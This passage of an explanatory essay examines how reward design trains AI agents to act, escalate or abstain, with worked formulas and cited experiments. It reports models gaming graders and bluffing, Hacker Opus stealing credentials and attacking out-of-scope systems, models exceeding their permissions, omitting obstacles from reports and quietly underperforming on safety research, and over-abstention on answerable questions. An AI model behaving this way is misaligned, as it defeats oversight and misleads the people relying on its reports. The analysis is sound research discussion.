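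DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did not train any models with rewards, so their study can't show how rewarding results affects a model. Half of the eight models in the study had thresholds of 91 per cent or more, which is evidence against the simplest form of the prediction, that such rewards make every model too eager to act. The eight models are also small or old compared with the leading models of late 2026.

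### When training favours a bluff

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, give much stronger evidence on cause and effect because they varied the reward while starting from the same model. In one of their tasks, a model has to say whether a short program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails, and a checker can confirm this. No test can confirm the answer "correct", because passing tests doesn't prove that a program has no errors. The model is therefore rewarded for answering "correct" without any check, so bluffing with that answer when the program is buggy is always rewarded.

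The server model could face a similar choice, although nobody hands over a decision in this task. It could treat the snapshots as unneeded and collect the reward for closing the ticket, or it could look for a log entry proving that the finance department still reads them.

Let the bluff pay b and a confirmed bug report pay r, and let p be the share of the starting model's bug reports that the checker confirms. A bluff earns b for certain, while an honest attempt earns p × r on average. The training algorithm, GRPO, generates several answers to the same question and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. Honest answers should therefore survive training when

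p × r / b > 1

Suppose p is 0.7 and r is 1. If the reward for bluffing is 0.8, the ratio is about 0.88 and training favours bluffing. If the reward is 0.5, the ratio is 1.4 and training favours looking for the bug. A server model that gets no reward for proving a deletion dangerous has a ratio of zero.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this in seven conditions: four with logic puzzles, two with models that judge programs, and one with school mathematics. They counted honesty as surviving if the model still gave the honest verdict in at least 60 per cent of the relevant cases at the end, and as collapsed if it did so in at most 20 per cent. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse. In six conditions they found both a ratio at which honesty collapsed and a higher one at which it survived. The range between the two includes 1 in four of these conditions and lies slightly below 1 in the other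 two. That is a good result for a formula without fitted constants, but it is less impressive for the two program-judging models, where the range runs from 0.95 to 2.00 and many different thresholds would fit.

The mathematics condition reverses the roles. Saying "I don't know" earns the sure payoff, while the honest act is to attempt an answer, and a collapsed model claims ignorance about problems it could solve. The same reward structure can therefore train a model either to skip warranted questions or to ask needless ones, depending on which action earns the sure payoff.

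Honesty sometimes survived below the threshold of 1 because the checker rewards only valid bug reports, so the model gets better at producing them and p rises. Honesty recovers if p rises enough before the model stops trying. To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random. The average reward was the same at the start, but there was no extra reward for improvement. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, honesty survived in five runs with the checker and in none with the lottery.

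They also recorded a forecast before running one set of experiments at a ratio of 0.92. It gave each of three runs with a checker a 4 to 13 per cent chance of surviving, and none survived. This is weak confirmation, since three failures were the most likely outcome and simply comparing the ratio with 1 also predicts them. They also predicted that the runs with a checker would stay more honest than the lottery runs even while failing, and from step 60 onwards every one of them did. This is stronger evidence, as the runs with a checker ended with 20 to 47 per cent honest verdicts, against at most 0.2 per cent under the lottery.

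Runs just above the threshold first moved towards bluffing, because the models learned to answer "correct" for correct programs and began giving the same answer for buggy ones. At a ratio of 1.25, the program-judging models' honest verdicts fell almost to zero and were still recovering when training ended, so a developer who stopped early would have got a model that bluffs. Rewarding bug reports too heavily also did harm. At a ratio of 3, the two models recognised only 45 and 52 per cent of correct programs as correct, down from 80 and 74 per cent before training.

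On one of the logic tasks, Bottman and Oblomkov examined the internal activations of ten models whose honesty had collapsed. Before training, they had fitted a simple classifier to predict the right answer from the model's activations. When applied to the collapsed models, it still ranked the two kinds of puzzle correctly in 92 to 99 per cent of pairs. The models still contained the information, but their answers no longer reflected it. Under the theory, the server model could similarly recognise a risk without asking about it.

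These results all come from models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, which are far smaller than commercial models and were trained for at most 200 steps. Most endpoints of the measured ranges come from a single run. The experiments show that a reward can have this effect, but the exact threshold may not hold for a large model on open-ended work.

### A large model trained on flawed tasks

Commercial models train in many environments, each consisting of a task, the tools to do it and a program that scores the result. These environments are often faulty. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a training run during which the developers merged 305 fixes across 114 collections of environment code. One public collection exposed the solution in the project's version history. Another included problems with no problem statement. A sensible programmer would ask what the assignment was, but a model rewarded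 only for passing tests gets no reward for asking.

To study what happens when a developer leaves such faults in place, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a large Claude model on 80 of the company's own environments that they knew a model could cheat. They published the results in August 2026 and called the trained model Hacker Opus. One simulation recreated a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face during a test. In it, Hacker Opus stole credentials, tried to fetch the answer key through Hugging Face and tried to take over the grader. In another simulation, it described outside systems as real and then attacked them, although its instructions put them out of bounds. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack in these tests.

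Astral Codex Ten, a blog that discusses the study, reports that Hacker Opus behaved no worse than the regular model on alignment tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot and resisted persuasion to escape onto the internet. But Anthropic could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible. Earlier work by Owain Evans and colleagues had found that bad behaviour spread much more widely. A model that they trained to write insecure code also gave dangerous advice to a bored user and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure.

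Astral Codex Ten calls the new result potentially very good news, because the damage seems confined to tasks that resemble graded ones. It also reports that the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist suspects long plans in pursuit of a goal stay confined to graded tasks, while quick habits, such as a clickbait writing style, carry over to everything. Both ideas still leave reason to worry about the server model. Its ordinary work looks like a graded task, because a program checks every ticket. Skipping a question is also probably closer to a quick habit than to a long plan, so if Nostalgebraist is right, it would carry over even to work that nobody grades.

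The study's conditions are also harsher than those Holmstrom and Milgrom modelled. Anthropic chose environments that rewarded cheating, whereas their theory requires only that the reward omit careful work. The study therefore shows how bad things can get, but it is weaker evidence about a developer whose checks are sound but incomplete. Teaching a model good character beforehand may not be enough to prevent cheating. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) gave the small open model gpt-oss-20b such training and then trained it on coding tasks where it could cheat. The model still cheated on new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, where an honest programmer would have stopped and reported the contradiction.

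### What developers report about their own models

Outside experiments, developers have described models exceeding their authority and leaving obstacles out of their reports. In the system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report that accompanies the model, OpenAI found that it was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts the rate at about 1 in 400 coding tasks taken from OpenAI's own employees. The rate covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service. OpenAI attributed the behaviour to overeagerness to finish the task and too permissive a reading of instructions. Rewarding finished tasks might be expected to produce such behaviour, but OpenAI's explanation is a diagnosis rather than an experimental result.

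Results for the next model, GPT-6 Astra, were mixed. OpenAI says that the model, released in September 2026, stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, Astra produced about half as many serious warnings in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But AISI found the opposite in simulated cybersecurity exercises, where Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, through software they depended on, in 29.2 per cent of runs, against 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra often recognised the task's limits in its reasoning and exceeded them anyway. The attacks became much rarer when AISI added an instruction that anything not listed was out of scope.

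OpenAI then cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the model used outside tools and services without permission and misreported what it had done. OpenAI released the model's successor in November, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on "blocker deception". Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes its summary, according to which the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when they reported their work. Such omissions are especially damaging to escalation, because if the server model closes a ticket without mentioning that it couldn't open half of the snapshots, the database team won't know there was anything to decide.

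In a post on how it measures alignment, OpenAI lists what its automated auditors have provoked models into doing. Models used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed validation checks that blocked their progress, and made up records to replace lost ones without telling the user. The auditors search for failures, so their findings show what can happen, not how often. Counts from ordinary use can miss failures. Anthropic's first search for cybersecurity incidents missed a set of transcripts from models with internet access. Anthropic later found a fourth incident among them, from January 2026, and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable. Such counts are even harder to interpret when models recognise tests.

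### Distortion, poor calibration or missing training

If the server model deletes the snapshots without asking, it may do so because the reward pushed it towards acting, because it is badly calibrated and wrongly treats the deletion as safe, or because nobody trained it on when to escalate and it follows habits from its other training. These explanations require different remedies, and some of the evidence can distinguish between them.

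Distortion by reward has the best experimental support, because Bottman and Oblomkov, and Qi and colleagues, each compared a model with its own earlier version. Poor calibration doesn't explain their results well, because the collapsed models still contained the right answer and Hacker Opus attacked systems it had described as real. A case at OpenAI also fits distortion by reward. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that GPT-6 Astra quietly held back on AI safety research when it should have refused openly. It completed 10 per cent of the items on hidden checklists in safety tests, against 16 per cent in capability tests. OpenAI found a grader that had scored concealed refusals higher than open ones, and no evidence of deliberate sabotage.

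Calibration clearly matters in the study by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, since their fine-tuned model failed when it had to estimate the accuracy itself. But Qwen3.5-9B got 36 per cent of its decisions wrong even when the prompt gave both the accuracy and the costs. Poor self-knowledge can't explain those errors, because the model didn't have to estimate anything about itself. Fine-tuning on worked calculations removed almost all of them, so a lack of training is the better explanation.

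Models can escalate badly because nobody trained them to do it, but also because training on other problems weakened a useful habit they already had. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a 2025 study by Song and colleagues in which reinforcement learning made models less willing to refuse unanswerable mathematics problems. Adding such problems to the training and rewarding refusal on them, a fairly simple change, restored the behaviour.

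Developers have also trained some of this behaviour directly. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that GPT-5 was trained to admit its limits or ask for clarification when a task was impossibly large or unclear. It also reports that training o3 to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting cut covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, from 13 to 0.4 per cent in tests. Some serious failures remained, and the model may have behaved better because it recognised the tests. Still, these findings and GPT-6 Astra's improvement on everyday coding tasks suggest that training on results does not have to make judgement worse.

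The reports on commercial models can't show how much each cause contributes, because successive models differ in far more than their rewards. A developer could find out for the server model by keeping a copy from before the ticket training and giving both versions the same tickets, once with the true risk and the costs written in and once without. If the trained version asks less than the old one even when the risk is written in, the reward is the cause. If both versions decide well with the risk written in and badly without it, they are poorly calibrated. If both decide badly even with it written in, they have never learned the rule.

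## Setting the rewards for acting, erring and escalating

If the server model has never learned when to escalate, its developer can try to teach it by setting a reward for each of a ticket's three possible outcomes. A correct action earns 1, a wrong action earns −L and an escalation earns −c, where L is the penalty for an error and c is the penalty for escalating.

Let p again be the model's probability of being right. Acting then earns, on average,

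p − (1 − p) × L = p × (1 + L) − L

while escalating earns −c for certain. The model gains by acting when

p > (L − c)/(1 + L)

With L = 3 and c = 0, the escalation threshold is 75 per cent. This matches the earlier example, because here too a wrong action scores 4 less than a correct one and an escalation scores 1 less. With no penalty for errors, the threshold is zero, so the model never gains by escalating, however unlikely it is to be right.

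Many combinations give the same threshold. Penalties of 7 for an error and 1 for asking also give 75 per cent, as does a scheme that gives 1 for a correct action, 0.75 for asking and 0 for an error. A model that simply maximised its average reward would treat them all alike, but a training algorithm may not.

### When the reward process misses errors

The formula assumes that the reward process catches every wrong action. Suppose it notices only a share d of them, the detection rate, and rewards the rest as correct. A wrong action then earns −L with probability d and 1 with probability 1 − d. Averaged over right and wrong actions, acting earns

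1 − (1 − p) × d × (1 + L)

which is more than −c when

p > 1 − (1 + c)/(d × (1 + L))

Each missed error lowers the threshold twice over, since it escapes the penalty and also collects the reward for good work. With no fee for asking, the numbers are:

| Detection rate (d) | Threshold with L = 3 | Penalty needed for 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 3 |
| 50% | 50% | 7 |
| 25% | 0% | 15 |
| 10% | always act | 39 |
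| 1% | always act | 399 |

A developer who knew d could read the right penalty off the last column. But the developer can't calculate d from the number of errors the checker caught without also knowing how many it missed. If the developer assumes d is 50 per cent and sets the penalty at 7, but d is actually 25 per cent, the model will act whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong.

Even a correct average detection rate isn't enough if the rate differs between kinds of ticket. Suppose the checker notices 80 per cent of bad software updates, which tend to crash something, but only 20 per cent of bad deletions. A penalty of 4 gives the right threshold of 75 per cent for updates but a threshold of zero for deletions. A penalty of 19 gives 75 per cent for deletions but 94 per cent for updates, so the model will escalate updates that it is 90 per cent sure of. No single penalty suits both,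 and any penalty sets a lower threshold for the kind of ticket where mistakes are harder to detect. Separate penalties would help if the developer knew both rates, but detection also varies within each kind, since some bad deletions break a website within minutes and others go unnoticed until a tax inspection.

The detection rate can also fall during training, because training favours the mistakes the checker misses. A penalty that was right at the start then becomes too small.

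Very large penalties can also remove the incentive to act, because checkers mark some correct actions as wrong. If this happens to a share f of correct actions and the penalty is L, a model that is certain of being right earns only 1 − f × (1 + L) on average. With a penalty of 15, a false alarm rate of 6.25 per cent reduces this average to zero, so acting is never better than escalating. With a penalty of 399, a rate of 0.25 per cent is enough. Random false alarms do little harm to a model that can only act, but they matter once it can avoid them by escalating.

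### The guessing argument

The lack of a penalty for wrong answers has become a prominent explanation of why language models make things up. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for expressing uncertainty, including SWE-bench, which asks models to repair software and checks whether the repair passes its tests, much as a program checks the server model's tickets.

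This argument is mainly about tests and applies to training indirectly. Developers choose their data, methods and models partly by benchmark scores, so a technique that makes a model answer "I don't know" more often looks like a regression if the model then makes fewer lucky guesses.

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target, t, and the scoring rule to each question's instructions. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. This is the three-way reward with no fee and a threshold of t. The penalty is 3 points (misprinted as 2 in the preprint) for a target of 75 per cent and 9 points for a target of 90 per cent.

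Teachers have long deducted marks for wrong answers, but telling the model the penalty with every question is newer. If the penalty is hidden, whether a cautious or a bold model does better depends on the grader. Stating it lets a single model adjust its caution to each question. The server model needs to do this because its tickets call for very different thresholds.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed version of the argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on 4,326 factual questions with four leading models of late 2025. They also tried a simple safeguard against false answers, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary right-or-wrong grading, the safeguard lowered every model's score, including Gemini 3 Pro's, which fell from 0.71 to 0.61. When the question stated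 a penalty of 1 for errors, the safeguard raised every score, including Gemini's, which rose from 0.46 to 0.55.

The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by never answering. Stating the stakes therefore doesn't replace training a model to respond to them. One way to train this response is to build the stated risk into the reward. *TIAR* (2026) describes a design by Wu and colleagues in which the user specifies a risk score t between 0 and 1, and abstaining earns 2t − 1. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones −1, the confidence threshold for answering is t.

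*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the guessing argument from benchmarks to reward models, which may favour confident and fluent text over accurate text. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold in practice and that it is difficult to judge how harmful an error would be. Their proposal also needs a grader that recognises wrong answers. Several of the benchmarks they reviewed use language models as graders, and they note that these may sometimes accept a bluff. If the grader misses three bluffs in four, a stated penalty of 3 does little to discourage guessing.

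A more basic objection is that the argument describes a rational test-taker, who would work out the best strategy from the rules. Training instead changes a model a little after each batch of attempts, and those changes may not lead to the threshold that the rules imply.

### What happened when researchers trained with three rewards

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for "I don't know" on medical multiple-choice questions. Its results for two small models include:

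| Model | Reward for "I don't know" | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3-2B | −0.5 | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | −0.25 | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7.0% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.3 | about 49% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

Qwen abstained on 41 per cent of questions, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5 to 10.3 per cent. Abstaining on that many at random would have left about 19 per cent wrong, so Qwen must have picked out many of the questions it would have missed. Granite barely did better than chance at a reward of −0.25, and at 0.3, the reward that made Qwen usefully cautious, it stopped answering altogether.

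The same training failed on open-ended questions. The models' early answers included "I don't know" so rarely that the algorithm had almost no examples to reinforce. A server model whose outputs never include a question would have the same problem, however large the reward for asking, unless the developer first gave it some examples of good questions.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) rewarded an admission of uncertainty as much as a correct answer. In the three-way formula this means c = −1, which puts the threshold at 100 per cent, so a model that maximised its reward would answer only when it was certain. After training, Qwen3-8B, which had rarely abstained before, abstained on 55.2 per cent of questions in PopQA, a trivia set, and 27.5 per cent in GPQA, a set of hard science questions. It still answered many questions it can't have been certain about. The paper explains that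 the easiest way for a model to earn more reward without changing much is to keep its confident answers and replace the doubtful ones with admissions of uncertainty. If so, the threshold a model ends up with depends on both the rewards and how far training moves it from its starting behaviour.

*TruthRL* (2025) used rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the answer is more than 50 per cent likely to be correct. With these rewards, its training algorithm, GRPO, favours abstaining over a wrong answer, which it does not do under right-or-wrong grading because both score the same.

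All these experiments used questions with known answers, so errors were much easier to catch than they are on the server model's tickets. They also measured abstention, which takes nobody's time, whereas the server model interrupts an engineer every time it asks about a snapshot.

### How a model learns to escalate everything

Granite's refusal to answer anything matches a failure described in *KARL* (2026), where models trained with rewards of 1, 0 and −1 abstained too much early in training and never recovered. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically how this can happen even when the rewards imply a sensible threshold.

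Suppose the server model trains on 100 tickets with L = 3 and c = 0. It is right half the time on the 70 hard tickets and 95 per cent of the time on the 30 easy ones. Acting earns an average of −1 on a hard ticket and 0.8 on an easy one. The model should therefore act on the easy tickets and ask about the hard ones, which earns an average of 0.24 per ticket.

At first, however, it acts on everything and averages −0.46. Training pushes it to act less on the 70 hard tickets, but the same parameters control its behaviour on every ticket, so it starts asking about the 30 easy ones too. Meanwhile its average reward climbs towards zero, which looks like steady improvement on the developer's chart even though the model is becoming useless.

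One might expect the easy tickets to pull the model back, since acting on them still pays. The trouble is that the pull depends on how often the model acts. Let s be its probability of acting on a ticket. Che and colleagues measure the model's inclination to act by the log-odds of s, and a small increase in this inclination changes the expected reward by

s × (1 − s) × (average gain from acting)

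The factor s × (1 − s) is 0.25 when the model acts on half the tickets and about 0.0001 when it acts on one in 10,000. A model that almost never acts rarely receives the reward that would teach it to act more, so it nearly stops learning.

The usual penalty for straying from the starting behaviour may not prevent the collapse. Che and colleagues show that its pull contains the same factor, multiplied by how far the log-odds have moved. Suppose a model starts by acting on 88 per cent of tickets. When it acts on only one in 10,000, its log-odds have moved more than five times as far as when it acted on half, yet the penalty pulls it back more than 400 times more weakly. Measuring the distance in the opposite direction would help, because that version of the penalty grows without limit as the probability of acting approaches zero, but developers don't normally use it.

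Che and colleagues argue that this kind of collapse requires three conditions: acting on everything loses reward on average, the model controls its behaviour on different tickets through shared and limited machinery, and escalation is one of the actions it chooses during training. If the model could adjust its behaviour on each ticket separately, it would settle close to the right threshold.

GRPO complicates this because its standard form rescales the rewards within each group of attempts. Suppose that in a group of eight, the model asks seven times and acts once. If the action was wrong, its rescaled reward is about −2.65, whether the penalty was 1, 3 or 100. If it was right, the rescaled reward is about +2.65. When actions are this rare, the algorithm in effect treats every penalty as 1 and trains the model towards a 50 per cent threshold for acting, whatever value of L the developer chose.

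Che and colleagues tested their account on Qwen2.5-1.5B with trivia questions. They tracked 500 questions that the model answered well, and within ten training steps its median probability of answering them fell from almost 100 per cent to below 1 per cent. All three runs collapsed in this way. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94 to 97 per cent of the time, so it was declining questions it could still answer correctly. In matched runs, the researchers removed only the reward signal from the harder questions, and the median stayed at 100 per cent. This is good evidence that training on the harder questions caused the model to stop answering the easier ones.

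A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, and the model did not begin answering again for about 6,000 steps. A developer can hardly count on such a late recovery, and the smaller model did not recover in 8,000 steps. Che and colleagues chose a mix of questions on which answering everything would lose reward, and they made the model commit to answering or refusing in its first word. Models that refuse in free text might behave differently.

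An awkward consequence of their first condition is that acting on everything loses reward exactly when the model's average chance of being right on its training tickets is below the threshold the developer wants to teach. In the example the average is 63.5 per cent and the threshold is 75. The medical experiment fits this pattern if an error there scored −1, as is usual. Granite was right on about 49 per cent of questions, so guessing earned it about −0.02 on average, while abstaining earned 0.3. Qwen, which didn't collapse, was right on up to 67.5 per cent, so guessing earned it up to 0.35, slightly more than abstaining.

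Teaching a 99.9 per cent threshold without this risk would therefore require tickets on which the model is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Adding easy tickets raises the model's average accuracy but leaves few examples of the dangerous cases that need the high threshold.

The developer can instead start with a mild penalty and raise it as the model improves. Bottman and Oblomkov tested penalties on school mathematics with a model that was right about 70 per cent of the time. At that accuracy, answering loses points on average if the penalty is above 2.3. With a penalty of about 9, the model ended up saying it didn't know how to solve problems that it could solve. With a penalty of about 3 it kept answering, probably because its accuracy rose during training. They tested a gradual schedule only on logic puzzles, where bluffing earned the guaranteed reward. Models that first trained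 on more favourable payoffs ended with 78 to 82 per cent honest verdicts, against at most 47 per cent for those that trained on the final payoffs from the start. It is not known whether this works for escalation, but it is easy to try.

### Fees and quotas for escalating

A fee for asking discourages a model from asking too much and reflects the real cost of an engineer's time, but it can prevent the collapse only by lowering the threshold for acting. With a penalty of 3, a fee of 1 lowers the threshold from 75 to 50 per cent, and a fee of 3 lowers it to zero. In the example with 100 tickets, a fee above 0.46 would make acting on everything better than asking about everything, which removes the first condition for collapse. But it would also lower the threshold below 63.5 per cent, the model's average chance of being right.

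Fees also make unnoticed errors more damaging. The developer can apply a fee to every escalation but can penalise only the errors that somebody notices. If the penalty is 3 and half of all errors are noticed, the threshold for acting is 50 per cent without a fee and zero with a fee of 1. A developer who adds a fee to account for engineers' time without raising the error penalty may train the model never to escalate.

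A model can also avoid a fee without making better decisions. If the fee applies to each message, the model can incur one fee instead of ten by asking one vague question about ten deletions rather than ten precise ones, and the engineer who approves it may not realise what she has approved. Or the model can fail to act in a way that the reward doesn't count as asking. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) analyses this second loophole for a company that runs an AI agent and pays an insurer for each risky action. If the agent's command is so garbled that the system can't read it, nothing happens, and a naive contract counts this as a free, safe outcome.

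If the average charge on a readable command is 5, the business value of the action is 2 and a failed command costs the company 1, then each garbled command saves the company 5 and loses it 3. The company therefore gains by choosing a less reliable model. Sending each garbled command to a human and charging a fee of at least 2 removes the gain. An insurer who doesn't know the company's value or costs can set the fee at the full charge of 5, which is enough as long as the value and failure cost add up to at least zero. In Chen's larger test, Kimi-K2.5 garbled about 36 per cent of its commands. This looks like unreliability rather than strategy, but the naive contract would still have rewarded it.

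Chen also considers a model that splits a risky action into small ones, or spreads it over several sessions that each start with a clean record. If the server model has to ask before deleting more than 100 gigabytes, it could delete the 400 gigabytes of snapshots in five batches and never ask. Chen proposes adding up everything under common control and penalising the total. This works for deletions, which are easy to measure in gigabytes, but it is harder for risks with no common unit.

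A quota controls the number of escalations directly. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) uses something close to a quota to train search agents, which are models that look up information before answering. It first estimates the model's chance of success on each question. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and abstaining earns roughly one minus the estimated chance of success. For example, abstaining earns about 0.8 on a question that the model gets right one time in five, and 0.1 on one that it gets right nine times in ten. These rewards imply a threshold of 50 per cent, below which abstaining earns more on average than answering. If the model abstains on a larger share of a batch than its estimated failure rate, the method subtracts a penalty from the reward for abstaining.

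The limit improves on a fixed quota by adapting to the difficulty of each batch, but it doesn't always match the threshold. If the model has a 30 per cent chance of answering each question in a batch correctly, it should abstain on all of them, but the method's expected abstention rate is only 70 per cent. The developer also needs the correct answers to estimate those chances.

A deeper weakness of a quota is that it fixes how often the model asks but not what it asks about. Suppose the server model handles 90 tickets on which it is 99 per cent sure and 10 on which it has an even chance of being right, and the penalty is 4 for an error and 1 for a question. Asking about the 10 doubtful tickets gives an expected total penalty of 13.6. Asking about 10 of the safe ones instead meets the same 10 per cent quota but gives 33.2, which is worse than the 23.6 from never asking. If the model gets credit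 for a ticket after the engineer approves its plan, the reward even favours asking about the safe ones, because engineers approve those fastest.

### Taking escalation out of the training choices

Che and colleagues propose a different fix, in which the model can't escalate during training. It answers every question and reports how likely its answer is to be right. It earns one reward for being right and another for an accurate probability. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had already trained models with this combination in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The developer applies the threshold only after training, letting the model act when its reported probability is high enough and making it escalate otherwise.

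The signal no longer vanishes, because the model reports a probability on every attempt and is scored on it. It can't stop learning about easy questions by declining to answer them. On the same mixture of questions that had caused the collapse, accuracy rose from 43 to 69 per cent, and the share of questions the model was confident enough to answer rose from 47 to about 80 per cent. The researchers read the probability from the model's internal activations, so they haven't shown that a probability the model writes out would work as well. A server model would also have to train on simulated servers, because during training it would carry out even the actions it considers reckless.

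This repair does not correct for errors the checker misses. If the checker catches only a quarter of the server model's wrong actions, the model learns to predict whether the checker will approve an action instead of whether the action is right. The checker will approve 90 per cent of deletions that have a 60 per cent chance of being right, so the model will report 90 per cent for them and pass a 75 per cent threshold. The model will report 75 per cent even for a deletion that is certain to be wrong.

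## Training a risk estimate and setting the escalation threshold separately

Keeping the estimate inside the model and the rule outside it, as Che and colleagues do, has advantages even where the three-way rewards would not collapse. If the penalties change, the developer only has to change the rule, whereas a model with the penalties built into its reward would need retraining. If the company hires a second database engineer and questions become less of a burden, the same model can start asking more often immediately. The rule can also require a probability of 75 per cent for restarts and 99.9 per cent for deletions. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* adds that engineers can log and monitor a stated probability, and that every attempt helps to train it, whereas a model trained directly to act or escalate learns about the penalties only from cases near the threshold.

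All of this depends on the model stating what it believes, so the developer needs a reward that makes honesty pay.

### Why an honest estimate scores best

Penalising the model by the distance between its stated probability of being right and the outcome (1 for a right action, 0 for a wrong one) rewards extreme estimates. If the model estimates a 65 per cent chance of being right, its average penalty is 0.455 if it reports 65 per cent, but only 0.35 if it reports 100 per cent. Training would push every estimate above a half up to certainty, and every estimate below a half down to zero.

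Squaring the distance solves the problem. The result is the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier, who wrote about checking weather forecasts in 1950. Let p be the model's true belief and x the probability it states. The model loses (1 − x)² with probability p and x² with probability 1 − p, so its average loss is

p × (1 − x)² + (1 − p) × x² = (x − p)² + p × (1 − p)

If the model states a probability x and believes the true probability is p, its expected penalty is x² − 2px + p, which equals (x − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term doesn't depend on x. The first is zero when x = p and positive otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true belief. Any rule that rewards true beliefs in this way is called a proper scoring rule.

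The logarithmic score is another such rule, with a loss of −ln(x) if the action was right and −ln(1 − x) if it was wrong. The average loss is lowest when x equals p, so honest reporting is again best. The two rules differ in how they treat confident mistakes, because the squared-error loss never exceeds 1 and the logarithmic loss has no upper limit. If an event happens, the logarithmic loss is 6.9 for a model that gave it a 0.1 per cent chance and infinite for a model that called it impossible.

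### Rare harms barely affect the score

Both rules favour honesty, but how strongly depends on the risk. In the table below, risk means the chance that an action is wrong, and extra loss means the amount the misstatement adds to the model's average loss.

| True risk | Stated risk | Extra squared-error loss | Extra logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 0.01 | 0.020 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.00008 | 0.007 |
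| 1% | 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.014 |
| 1% | 0% | 0.0001 | infinite |

Under squared error, a model that says 1 per cent when the risk is 0.1 per cent incurs an extra loss of 0.009², or about 0.00008. This gives it a correct but very weak incentive to lower its estimate. Saying 40 per cent when the risk is 50 per cent adds over 120 times as much loss, even though, with penalties of 4 and 1, the model should ask at either risk level and the error doesn't change its decision.

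Small errors in a risk estimate can lead to harmful decisions. Suppose a wrong deletion is as bad as asking 500 questions, so the model should ask whenever the risk exceeds 0.2 per cent. If it estimates the risk at 0.1 per cent when the true risk is 1 per cent, it deletes without asking. The expected harm is then equivalent to five questions, when the model could have asked just one.

The logarithmic score changes the relative sizes of the penalties, so the harmless mistake in the first row is penalised only three times as much as the mistake in the second. Multiplying the whole score by 1,000 wouldn't do this, because it would enlarge every penalty by the same factor. The logarithmic score also penalises understating a small risk more than overstating it, which suits a model that can delete databases.

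The economist Joshua Gans (2026) reaches a similar ranking by a different method in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*. He compares the curvature of the two rules' average losses, which measures how much a forecaster gains by distinguishing cases more finely. The curvature is 2 at every probability for squared error, but for the logarithmic score it rises from 4 at a risk of 50 per cent to about 1,000 at a risk of 0.1 per cent. Gans concludes that the logarithmic score should lead to more informative estimates if the scale of the loss and the difficulty of learning stay the same.

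A scoring rule cannot teach a model about harms that never occur in training. If no deletion in a training run is disastrous, a model gets the best score by assigning zero risk to every deletion.

### Rewarding accuracy and honesty together

The server model also has to fix servers, but a reward for honest estimates alone gives a perfect score to a model that deliberately answers wrongly and states a confidence of zero. Damani and colleagues saw this happen when they took a model already trained for accuracy and trained it further on the squared-error score alone. It began to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, so its accuracy fell to zero while its calibration was perfect. A server model that did the same would write useless plans, and the external threshold would escalate every ticket.

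Their solution adds a reward of 1 for a correct answer. If the model reports the true probability p that its answer is right, its average reward is p − p × (1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model earns the most by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true probability.

The logarithmic score works less well with the same reward because it can favour sabotage. A system that fails deliberately and reports zero confidence gets 0, while an honest attempt with an even chance of success gets 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. Sabotage therefore has a higher expected reward than any attempt with less than about a 65 per cent chance of success.

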